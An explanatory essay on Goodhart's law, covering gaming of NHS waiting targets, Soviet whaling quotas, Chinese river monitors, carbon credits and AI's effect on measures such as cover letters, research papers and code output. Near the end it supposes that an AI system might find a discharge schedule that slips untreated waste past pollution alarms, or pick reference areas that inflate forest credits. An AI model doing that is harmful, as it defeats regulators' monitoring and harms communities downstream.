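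The reduction in deaths shrank from 14% within a month to 3% within a year, so some patients may have lived only a little longer. Treatment costs over 30 days rose by about 5%. If the benefit lasts exactly one year and there are no later costs, the cost works out at $43,000 per year of life gained, around the top of the range that British authorities considered good value.

Bunching measures only the short-run effect of the deadline itself, with the department's staff and computers unchanged. It misses some of what changed after hospitals began to organise emergency care around the deadline. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care; a review study* mentions research in which junior doctors lost chances to learn, for example because they referred patients with complicated wounds to other departments instead of practising stitching them. Death rates from 2012 cannot show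 whether this made doctors worse at their jobs ten years later.

### What the waiting figures left out

Bevan and Hood are much less confident that the reported improvements were real. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit for life-threatening calls. These trusts' records, like those of the emergency departments, had a spike just inside the limit. Such a spike can come from faster care or false records, and we can tell which only by checking a separate outcome, such as deaths.

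The ambulance limit seemed an unusually good target. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) quotes an official claim that meeting it could save as many as 1,800 people under 75 a year after heart attacks. Saving them requires ambulances to arrive sooner, so changing nine minutes to eight in the records does not help.

To meet a four-hour target, some emergency departments made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of dealing with them in time. Others brought in extra staff while officials were measuring. To meet another target, for finding emergency patients a bed, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

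Patients' own reports suggest that such practices affected the official figures. In 2004–05 those figures showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. People misjudge how long they have waited, so the survey isn't exact. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients noticed an improvement too, though a smaller one than the official figures implied.

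In the worst case in Bevan and Hood, a hospital met its target for new eye appointments without needing to falsify records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which the target did not count. People with glaucoma, for example, may need regular check-ups for life. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the cancellations and delays.

Nobody knows how common such cases were, because no one audited the figures systematically. Spot checks of 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood suggest that the government may have preferred not to check. They concluded in 2006 that reported performance had improved dramatically, but that nobody could say how much of the improvement was genuine. That was fair at the time, though comparisons with Scotland and Wales have since made it hard to believe that the improvement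 was entirely false, because English hospitals did admit more patients. But those comparisons also rely on official waiting times, which start only when a patient joins the list.

*Disclosing Total Waiting Times for Joint Replacement* (Marques, Noble and colleagues, 2014) linked the records of patients who had a joint replacement to their earlier outpatient appointments. Between 2006–07 and 2008–09 official waits fell sharply, but the total time from first referral to operation did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer on appointments and tests before they joined the waiting list. For example, a patient who once would have waited two months for a decision and six for surgery might now wait five months for the decision and three for surgery.

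*Outsourcing National Health Service Surgery to the Private Sector* puts the average wait for a hip replacement at 250 days in 2001–02 and 84 days in 2008–09. The data from Marques and colleagues cover only the last part of this period and one kind of surgery, so they don't show that hospitals had been moving the wait to before the list from the start. If hospitals had done so, most of the fall would mean nothing to patients. Propper and colleagues found that in the earlier years the targets led English hospitals to add 8% more patients to their lists, which is not what one would expect if hospitals were keeping people off them. Perhaps the early gains were real, and hospitals began delaying patients before listing them, when the wait wasn't counted, only once further gains became difficult.

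Critics of targets in English hospitals usually cite the scandal at the Mid Staffordshire trust. High death rates and an outcry from patients and their relatives led to an investigation, which produced a damning report in March 2009, and then to the Francis inquiry of 2010. *Patient neglect in healthcare institutions*, a research review, records that patients went without enough food and water and lay in dirty beds. Staff ignored some who asked for help getting to the toilet.

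Francis blamed targets in part. *Healthcare scandals and the failings of doctors*, a comparison of official inquiries, lists "target-driven priorities" among the faults he found in the trust's culture, along with bullying, low morale, denial and doctors' lack of involvement with management. The review of neglect adds heavy workloads and too few staff. A hospital with too few nurses would probably have neglected patients even without targets. But a manager afraid of missing a deadline has a reason to take nurses from an old people's ward, where nobody counts how many patients get a drink of water.

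The scandal is consistent with the national studies, because the average over some 200 trusts can improve while care at one of them becomes terrible. Bevan and Hood had warned in 2006 that a trust could earn three stars while providing a scandalously bad clinical service. The scandal isn't an argument against measurement either. A report by Dr Foster, a company that analyses hospital data, criticised the health service's obsession with targets but credited published data with helping to expose Mid Staffordshire, according to the trade magazine National Health Executive.

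### Schools and police forces

In schools and police forces, the people under pressure to meet targets often produce the figures themselves. Teachers may supervise the tests that officials use to judge them, and police officers write the crime reports.

A teacher who corrects a pupil's test answers raises his score without teaching him anything he can use later, so how pupils fare years afterwards is a better guide to a target's net effect than their scores. Deming and colleagues found that the long-run effects of holding Texas schools accountable for test results differed by type of school. This makes sense if schools start from different places, as the example of the invented school with 100 hours showed. If as many schools in a state gain from the target as lose, the average effect could be close to zero even though the target affects both groups a great deal.

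Cheating by teachers is a separate question, which Jacob and Levitt have studied. The teacher in Greenville who gave out the answers shows that it happens, but we can't tell from one case how common it is.

Publishing results may not be enough to change anything. Besley and colleagues cite research which found that publishing performance measures had little effect on Norwegian primary schools. This fits the comparison between England and Wales, where targets had much more effect when managers stood to lose their jobs. But stronger penalties also make cheating more tempting.

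The best-known system of this kind in American policing is CompStat, which departments use to manage commanders by crime statistics. A commander who wants fewer burglaries in his figures has the same three options as a hospital manager. He can send officers to the streets where burglars are active, or move them there from domestic violence cases, which the burglary figures do not count. He can also have a burglary recorded as lost property.

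Recorded burglary falls in each case. To tell these responses apart, researchers need figures that the police cannot easily change, such as victim surveys, insurance claims or the number of murders. They also need to look at other cities, because crime may be falling everywhere. A drop in recorded crime after a department adopts CompStat is not by itself evidence that the system works or that officers are falsifying records.

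Crime targets are easier to trust when the organisations being judged don't collect the figures themselves. Besley and colleagues cite a review of six schemes for "naming and shaming" poor performers, which found only one to be effective, although later evidence suggested that a second had also worked. The one the review found effective was a British index of car theft that put pressure on manufacturers, who could fit better locks but couldn't stop owners from reporting thefts to the police.

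### When targets helped

Nobody has tested these targets by varying one condition at a time, so any explanation of why some worked better than others is partly guesswork. The most important difference is probably how close the proxy was to the goal. A long wait for surgery is bad in itself, and a long wait in an emergency department may be fatal, so hospitals that really reduced waits were doing something patients wanted. The number of new eye appointments, by contrast, is a good proxy only if patients also get their follow-ups.

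The effect of a target also depends on how bad things were at the start. When patients can wait 18 months for an operation, a hospital can make large, useful cuts in waiting times before further cuts become too expensive. Propper and colleagues suggest that because nearly everyone agreed waits were too long, staff may have adopted the target as a mission and worked harder without extra pay.

Hospitals also had the time and money to improve. The government announced the waiting-list limits years ahead and increased spending while they took effect. A manager who can't treat more patients can meet a target only by neglecting something else or by gaming. Hospitals later struggled even with the relaxed four-hour target. *Who breaches the four-hour emergency department wait time target?* reports that in one quarter of 2016–17 nearly 10% of patients in major emergency departments stayed longer than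 four hours, about twice the share the target allowed. But money alone was not enough, since Wales had a similar increase in spending without a similar improvement.

The damage was probably smaller where someone also monitored the work that the main target didn't measure. Besley and colleagues note that the star ratings also counted death rates, readmissions and surveys of patients and staff, and that inspectors visited hospitals and might have noticed flagrant neglect. These checks were far from perfect, as Mid Staffordshire shows. They also make it harder to tell what effect the waiting targets would have had alone.

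Finally, a target is safer when the people it judges can't choose what gets recorded. Independent audits would have caught some of the altered ambulance times, but not the delays before joint replacement patients joined the waiting list, because their official waits may have been accurate. Those waits had to be measured from an earlier date. The English government adopted a limit of 18 weeks from a family doctor's referral to treatment, to take effect by 2008, which leaves a hospital much less to gain from delaying the decision to operate.

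## Environmental damage that the measure leaves out

People may not notice damage to whales or rivers until somebody measures it, whereas a patient who waits too long for an operation can complain even if the official figures look good. A production target may ignore how much of a resource is left, a pollution target may be enforced only near measuring stations, and a payment for destroying pollution may encourage firms to make more of it first. There are well-documented cases of these problems in Soviet whaling, Chinese rivers and the carbon market, respectively.

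### Whaling under a production plan

Suppose a population of 1,000 whales grows by 5% a year, and planners tell a fleet to catch 100 a year. The fleet meets its target for 14 years, which leaves about 20 whales. Anyone who sees only the catch figures notices no problem until the fifteenth year. If the planners had set the target at 50 whales a year, the fleet could have kept meeting it indefinitely.

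The Soviet State Planning Committee set production targets for whaling without regard to how many whales there were, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough*, which draws on formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. Whalers who met the target earned a bonus of 25% to 60% of their salary, while those who did poorly could lose a well-paid job. Planners often set the next year's target at the level the whalers had just reached, so a good season made that target harder to meet.

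Soviet fleets killed an estimated 534,119 whales and hid 178,726 of them from the International Whaling Commission, the body that sets catch limits. In the Antarctic they reported 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721. Two fleets killed about 25,000 of those humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had to close because too few whales were left.

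The inspectors' reports show that the target directly drove the illegal hunting. In 1966, 73% of the whales that the Dalniy Vostok fleet caught were illegal, and the fleet still missed its target. Two years later, its inspectors received two telegrams at once. In one, a senior official in the fisheries ministry objected to the illegal catches. The other suggested that the fleet produce 12,000 tonnes more than planned. When the inspectors issued their strictest warnings, captains began avoiding nursing females and caught nothing for three days. The ministry then told the inspectors to help ensure that the fleet met the plan.

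Falsified records also led the commission to worsen the damage. In the North Pacific, Soviet whalers killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 metres to 9.2 to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which they had already severely depleted.

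The targets helped supply the fats and oil that the Soviet Union badly needed after the war. Whaling also provided jobs, and the large new fleets seem to have made a profit until the late 1960s. One published calculation suggested that producing whale oil cost the Soviet Union 2.4 times as much as buying it would have, but Ivashchenko and Clapham reject it because it relied on the false catch figures and on prices from elsewhere in Europe.

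The inspectors' reports leave little doubt that the targets made the collapse worse, though it is hard to know how many whales the Soviet fleets would have killed without the plan. The targets were also not the only cause. Other countries hunted for profit under limits that were too high, and Japan falsified some of its sperm whale data too.

### Cleaner water upstream of the monitor

The Chinese government built several hundred stations along its main rivers to measure water quality. In the 1990s it used them mostly for science. From 2003 it set targets for their readings, and the readings began to affect whether local officials were promoted. But a station can detect pollution only from factories upstream, so officials had a strong reason to clean up those just above it and little reason to clean up those just below it.

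*Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, by He, Wang and Zhang, used this to estimate what officials did, by comparing polluting firms just upstream of a station with similar firms just downstream. The upstream firms discharged over 57% less pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the waste in the water. They also produced over 24% less from the same labour and equipment, largely because they had spent money on equipment to cut pollution, which added nothing to output.

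The comparison works only if the firms would otherwise have been alike, and several checks support that assumption. The government had chosen most of the sites for hydrological reasons, before the readings mattered to anyone's career. The productivity gap appeared only after 2003 and only in polluting industries, and it came mostly from cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion. The gap was also larger at automatic stations, which suggests that officials had been manipulating readings at the manual ones.

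The gap does not show that the target made downstream firms dirtier. Suppose one factory upstream of a station and another downstream each discharge 100 tonnes a year. If the upstream factory cuts its discharge to 43 tonnes and the downstream one changes nothing, the river is cleaner. But the station's reading would suggest a 57% improvement, while the total from both factories has fallen by only 28.5%.

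China's rivers probably did become cleaner. Between 2002 and 2007 the average reading improved by more than 0.6 grades on a six-grade scale, and national industrial COD emissions began to fall after 2003. Deaths are a better check than readings and official totals, which can be misleading. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that new automatic stations reduced waste water from upstream counties by 22% and deaths from digestive diseases by about 2.3 per 10,000 people. This is strong evidence that the targets did more than improve the readings.

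Regulating industrial COD cost China more than 800 billion yuan between 2000 and 2007, according to a very rough calculation by He and colleagues. Each additional tonne of pollution is usually harder to remove from the same factory, so officials could probably have achieved the same reduction more cheaply by spreading the cuts across factories both upstream and downstream of the monitoring stations.

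Chen, Kahn and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that rules for the Yangtze pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste harmed more people as it flowed downstream. Because the rules focused on chemical oxygen demand (COD), local officials also had little reason to tackle other pollutants that did more harm.

### Making waste gas to destroy it

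Factories that make a common coolant also produce a waste gas called HFC-23. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, governments treated a tonne of it as warming the climate about as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Through the treaty's Joint Implementation scheme, a factory in an industrialised country could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, that it kept out of the air. Another country could then buy the credit and emit an extra tonne.

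Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned 11,700 credits. At the mid-2011 price of just over €10 each, the credits were worth more than €117,000, far more than it cost to burn the gas, so a factory could make money by producing extra waste.

Suppose a factory would normally release two tonnes of HFC-23 a year. If it destroys them and sells 23,400 credits, the buyer's extra emissions cancel out the reduction, and the only gain is that the buyer meets its obligations more cheaply. But if the factory raises its waste to six tonnes and destroys all of it, it can sell 70,200 credits. The real reduction is still equivalent to 23,400 tonnes of CO2, so total emissions are 46,800 tonnes of CO2 equivalent higher than without the scheme. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that the harm comes from the buyer's emissions, because the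 factory destroys the extra gas.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that four Russian plants had done this with HFC-23 or with sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), an even more powerful greenhouse gas. Their results appear in *Has JI Reduced GHG Emissions?* (2015), the Stockholm Environment Institute's evaluation of the scheme. Two of the projects used rules designed to prevent overproduction until 2011. After they dropped the rules, waste rose abruptly to unprecedented levels. Waste also rose at another project, which had never used such rules. Yeo reports that the rate at which production generated SF₆ waste at one plant rose from 2% to 16.9%.

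Waste jumped at each plant just when it became profitable, which makes an innocent explanation unlikely. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per tonne of output, not from making more coolant or SF₆. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that 28 to 33 million credits were excessive, or 66% to 79% of those issued without the protective rules. The projects did destroy gas that the plants would otherwise have released, and some of their 54 million credits represented real reductions.

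Plants in developing countries could earn credits under a sister scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* reports that these plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. But the net effect there may have been small. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, a study of 12 projects in China and Mexico by the research institute RFF found that reductions that earned no credits nearly made up for the undeserved credits.

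### Credits for doing nothing

In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that about 812 million of 972 million carbon credits probably did not represent real reductions. HFC-23 credits came out best in the assessment, even though they are the most notorious kind.

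| Type of project | Share of credited reductions that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆ | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | none detected |
| Forest management in the United States | none detected |

Most of the bad credits came from paying people for what they would have done anyway, or for reductions that never happened, rather than from people polluting on purpose. American forest owners could earn credits if their land held more carbon than the regional average. Many who joined had been cutting fewer trees than average for decades, so they could collect credits without changing anything. In a trial in India, researchers gave efficient stoves to randomly chosen households and found no significant drop in wood use. Two fifths of the households that received one kept using their old stove, and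 the researchers suspected that some families also cooked larger meals.

These estimates are uncertain. The studies cover only 19% of all credits issued by the main schemes, and Probst and colleagues count a project type as achieving nothing if researchers could not detect an effect. The HFC-23 figure comes from only a handful of plants. For the 26 deforestation projects that two research teams both examined, one team estimated that 10.5% of the credited reductions were real and the other 18.5%. By either estimate, more than four in five of those projects' credits did not represent real reductions.

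A carbon credit that doesn't represent a real reduction can also do more harm than a wasted subsidy, because the buyer may use it as permission to pollute. The Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds* that this may be true of Joint Implementation credits for about 600 million tonnes of emissions. European firms used almost two thirds of the scheme's credits, and this may have weakened the European Union's emissions target by about 400 million tonnes.

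### How AI could change the damage

AI could make it cheaper to extract resources under a bad target. The Dalniy Vostok fleet missed its target in 1966 partly because it could not find enough whales. Software that predicted where the remaining whales were would have helped it meet the target and left fewer alive. If inspectors had enforced a sensible catch limit, the same software would only have saved fuel. This scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why the effect of a more efficient tool depends on what its users are rewarded for.

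A similar problem arises when greater efficiency makes something cheaper to use. People then use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose AI cuts the fuel a car burns per mile by 20%. If people respond by driving 25% more, they burn as much fuel as before. A government that rewarded carmakers for reducing fuel use per mile would count this as a success, even though total emissions had not changed.

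The International Energy Agency (IEA) thinks widespread use of AI to run energy systems more efficiently could prevent far more emissions than data centres cause. It also warns of rebound effects, for example if people give up public transport for self-driving cars. Both are projections, and the savings depend on companies and governments overcoming barriers to adoption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports the IEA's finding that policies to promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of global energy demand.

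People are already good at finding gaps in environmental rules, and AI might find them too. *Pollution in the Rain* (Zhao and Yuan, 2026) uses daily readings from 147 automatic stations on Chinese rivers between 2014 and 2019. Heavy rain should dilute pollution, and after a storm chemical oxygen demand (COD), a measure of organic pollution, did fall where there was little industry. But it rose where there were many polluting factories upstream. Zhao and Yuan conclude that factories had stored untreated waste and released it in the rain, when the extra water would keep the concentration below the level that triggers an alarm.

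These releases add up to an estimated 75,000 tonnes of COD a year, enough to offset 43% of the industrial reduction that the government planned for 2016 to 2020. The releases dropped sharply when national inspectors arrived, then returned to their old level within a month after the inspectors left.

The factories needed only a storage tank and a valve, so the case isn't evidence about AI. But a company could give an AI system its treatment costs, the weather forecast and the alarm threshold, and ask for the cheapest schedule that sets off no alarms. The system might rediscover the trick without anyone at the company intending to cheat. A developer of forest credits has to choose a reference area to estimate how many trees loggers would otherwise have cut, and AI could search thousands of areas for the one that justifies the most credits. Regulators could use AI to look for the same tricks,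 so it isn't clear which side would gain more.

### The electricity AI uses

AI's own demand for electricity is much better documented. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres, including those not used for AI, at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. That was about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 given in IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency first projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3% of world demand. It later forecast 1,000, with sites designed for AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

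In 2025, electricity use rose by 17% at data centres overall and by 50% at those focused on AI, while world electricity demand rose by 3% (Spencer Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*). Yet the IEA expects data centres to cause less than 1.5% of energy-sector emissions over the decade to 2035, even if their emissions double.

The local effects can be larger. US coal use rose partly because the Trump administration pushed to delay coal plant closures to meet electricity demand from data centres, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026).

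AI's electricity use harms the environment, but that alone doesn't make it a case of Goodhart's law. A steelworks also uses a lot of electricity, whether or not anyone has set it a bad target. Goodhart's law would apply if, for instance, a company rewarded its engineers for reducing the energy needed per AI task and treated that as reducing its environmental impact. Modern Power Systems reports that each task is becoming more efficient while total demand keeps rising, so the company could improve on its measure every year and still use more electricity. It could also claim to have offset its emissions by buying forest credits that had no real effect.

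### What a better measure can't undo

Some of this damage is fairly easy to repair. The pollution that COD measures fades within a few kilometres of a factory, so a river can recover once officials enforce the rules both upstream and downstream of a monitoring station. More persistent pollutants can stay in the water or mud much longer, and the deaths that polluted water has already caused can't be undone.

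The damage from bad carbon credits is harder to undo. A government can ban the credits immediately, but the carbon dioxide that buyers have already emitted will affect the climate for centuries unless somebody removes it. People could still make up for most of the damage by paying for real, additional reductions elsewhere.

Money cannot bring back an extinct species, and damage can be permanent even when some animals survive. Soviet whalers killed 681 North Pacific right whales, reported 11 of them, and probably removed most of the remaining eastern population. Ivashchenko and Clapham cite a 2011 estimate that only 30 whales were left in that population. *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) warns that the catches may have irreversibly damaged its chance of recovery. International rules banned commercial hunting of the species throughout this period, so the problem was poor enforcement more than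 a poor rule. Large-scale illegal whaling ended only after international observers joined the fleets in 1972.

The speed of extraction therefore matters as well as the total. In the example of 1,000 whales, suppose better technology lets planners double the target to 200 a year. The fleet could then meet the target for five years instead of 14. If a government took ten years to notice the problem and ban hunting, about 370 whales would remain under the original target, and they could grow back to 1,000 in another 20 years. Under the doubled target, none would remain if the fleet could find every last whale.

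## People and firms using AI to raise their numbers

AI can ruin a measure even when nobody cheats or focuses too heavily on the score. Many measures work only because a good score takes effort, and takes less effort for people who have the quality being measured. Economists call such a score a costly signal and usually trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. For example, an employer may not care about cover letters in themselves, but a letter that responds closely to the job advert suggests that the applicant is keen and understands the work.

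Suppose 50 good programmers and 50 poor ones apply for a job. A good programmer needs one hour to write a convincing letter about the project, while a poor one needs four, because he has to look up half the terms. They all value their time at £20 an hour, and a convincing letter improves an applicant's chances by an amount worth £40 to him. The good programmers therefore write one, which costs them £20 of their time, and the poor ones, whom it would cost £80, send a standard letter. The employer can pick anybody with a convincing letter and be sure of getting a good programmer.

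Now suppose AI lets everybody write a convincing letter in three minutes, or £1 worth of their time. All 100 applicants send one, and an employer who picks among them at random gets a good programmer only half the time. The letters have improved and the good programmers have each saved nearly an hour, but the employer can no longer learn anything from what they wrote. He may lose very little if he can give applicants a short programming test, but he will hire worse people if he has nothing else to go on.

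Faster writing doesn't always have this effect. If AI had cut everyone's writing time by only a quarter, a poor programmer would still have had to spend £60 worth of time on a letter worth £40 to him, and the letters would have been as informative as before.

### Cover letters

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this mechanism on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between 2021 and mid-2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and took points away if the worker had copied it from another application. The site's click records showed that before ChatGPT, applicants took an average of about a minute and a half between opening the advert and applying.

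Even that small effort was informative. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, workers who took longer wrote better-fitting proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers therefore valued good proposals, and raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26.

By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15, and the score no longer predicted how well a worker would do the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. But the time a worker spent on an application still predicted good work. The site still had careful workers, but employers had become worse at recognising them.

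Galdin and Silbert estimated how this affects hiring by modeling the market as it was before ChatGPT and then removing proposals from the model. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these changes in real hiring. The simulation treats proposals as worthless, but real employers still gave them some weight in 2024. It also leaves out AI's other effects, such as helping a weak programmer do the job.

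The simulated losses are also smaller than one would expect from those two figures. The combined gains of workers and employers fall by only 1%. Employers come out very slightly ahead because they pay 5% less, which more than offsets hiring less able workers. Workers lose 4%, even though they no longer spend any time writing.

The site's actual records don't show a collapse either. After ChatGPT's release, the hiring rate was 97% of its earlier level and the job completion rate was 99%. These figures could miss some damage if AI helped badly chosen workers finish their jobs. Still, the evidence that proposals became less informative is much stronger than the evidence that employers got worse work. Able workers who can't prove their ability probably have the most to lose. They also face more competition, since the average job now attracts 63 applications instead of 29.

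### Scientific papers

Universities often judge researchers by how many papers they publish, a practice known as "publish or perish". Clarke tentatively suggests, without measuring the effect, that it does some harm but may be positive on balance, because academics still produce a lot of important work and it isn't obvious what would be better. The practice also depends on papers being hard to produce, because a researcher who has to spend months on each one has some reason to choose a question worth answering.

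Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million papers posted to three online archives between 2018 and mid-2024. They inferred AI use from the wording of the abstracts. They compared how authors' output changed after their first apparent use of AI with how it changed for similar authors who showed no sign of using it. The apparent users' output rose by 36% in the archive covering physics, mathematics and computing, by 53% in biology and by 60% in the social sciences.

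AI may not have caused all of this increase. A biologist who posts five papers in a year gives the detector five chances to flag her, so the method may tend to date her adoption of AI to a busy period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem and don't claim to have shown causation.

Some of the extra papers are probably a real gain. Output rose by 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, but by 24% to 46% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If a chemist in Seoul no longer spends weeks polishing her English, she has more time for research. AI may also help researchers find neglected work. After Microsoft added an AI chat to its Bing search engine in 2023, people who reached one of the archives through Bing opened books 26% more often, relative to people who came from Google.

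However, good prose became a worse guide to good research. Kusumegi and colleagues measured how complex the writing was by the length of its words and sentences. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

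Editors usually don't know which papers AI helped to write, so the two patterns partly cancel out. If they did know, they could still learn something from the prose of those papers by being more suspicious of the elaborate ones. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on the reputation of authors and their universities instead of the prose. That would hurt many of the researchers whom AI has helped with their English.

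These results concern one sign of quality and don't show that science got worse. If researchers write 50% more papers and the same share are good, science gains, although reviewers have more to read. Somebody has to check the research itself to find out whether that share has fallen.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES data to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single condition, such as depression. NHANES is a large American health survey whose data anyone can download. They found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

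The survey's latest round has more than 700 variables. If somebody tested 700 variables that had nothing to do with depression, about 35 would appear linked to it by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and each could become a paper. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers, each linking depression to some factor. When they corrected for the 28 separate tests, only 13 of the links remained statistically significant.

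The other 15 links aren't necessarily false. Nobody knows how many more links researchers tested but never published, so some of the 13 may be false. The choice of data also raises suspicion. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years. Two of these examined its link with diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had suitable data from 1999 to 2020.

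The goal probably did suffer in this case, because unreliable findings entered the medical literature. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, note that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals. But AI's role is much less clear. Suchak and colleagues did not measure whether the authors had used it, and the number of papers had already jumped in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month. Free software for extracting the survey data had also made such papers easier to produce, and some may have come from paper mills, businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated papers to researchers who need publications.

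### Software

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

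The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To find out how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by about 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026.

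The researchers are more confident that there was a gain than they are about its size. Two stricter methods gave average gains after adoption of only 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. However, these methods probably understate a benefit that grows with practice.

The easiest way to game this target is to split one change into two. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have done that. The number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output barely changed when the company announced the target, and rose only as individual developers started using AI.

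This is good evidence against splitting, but weaker evidence that the extra work was useful. AI also makes lines of code easy to produce, so longer pull requests may not contain more useful work. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

The target did not measure how carefully colleagues reviewed the code. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews took over much of the work, rising from 19% of pull requests to 84%. The extra output also cost money, with spending on one of the AI tools rising from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

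So far there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, as developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But that measure would not detect slower damage, such as a program that nobody at the company understands any more. The company probably did become more productive, though by less than the doubling suggests. Conditions were also unusually good, with no limit on how much AI its developers could use.

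In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether extra code becomes software that people use. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated combined effect of adopting three generations of AI tools, from programs that finish a line of code to agents that work on their own. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together, and a release is a version that the developer publishes for others to use.

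| What they counted | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A manager who counted lines of code would see an enormous gain from AI, while one who counted releases would see a useful but much smaller gain of 30%. The two measures can differ this much without anyone gaming them. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to bottlenecks in the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases, which limits how much faster software can be released.

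Releases are also only a proxy, since a release may have no users. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen sharply since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less sharply in Google's Play Store, and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four, and the share of new apps with almost no users went up.

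The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for some of the benefit. AI seems to have helped software developers achieve somewhat more, and to have raised the usual measures of their work by much more than that.

### Rewarding people for using AI

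Some technology companies also counted how much AI their employees used, usually in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes. An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how many tokens they used. According to Fortune (2026), they used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The highest-ranked user used 281 billion tokens, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

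Amazon also had a leaderboard that ranked employees by their token use. It told them that their token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the ranking, including one whose managers had complained about too little AI use. Amazon then closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its purpose of encouraging people to use the tools.

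That may be partly true, since people often need a push to try something new and a ranking could have provided it. But token use measures a cost, which makes it an especially poor measure of useful work. An employee who solves a problem with one short question ranks below a colleague who has an agent rewrite the same document all night. The reports show that some employees gamed the rankings and wasted money, but not how much of the total use was waste or whether the companies benefited from the rest.

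### Hospital bills

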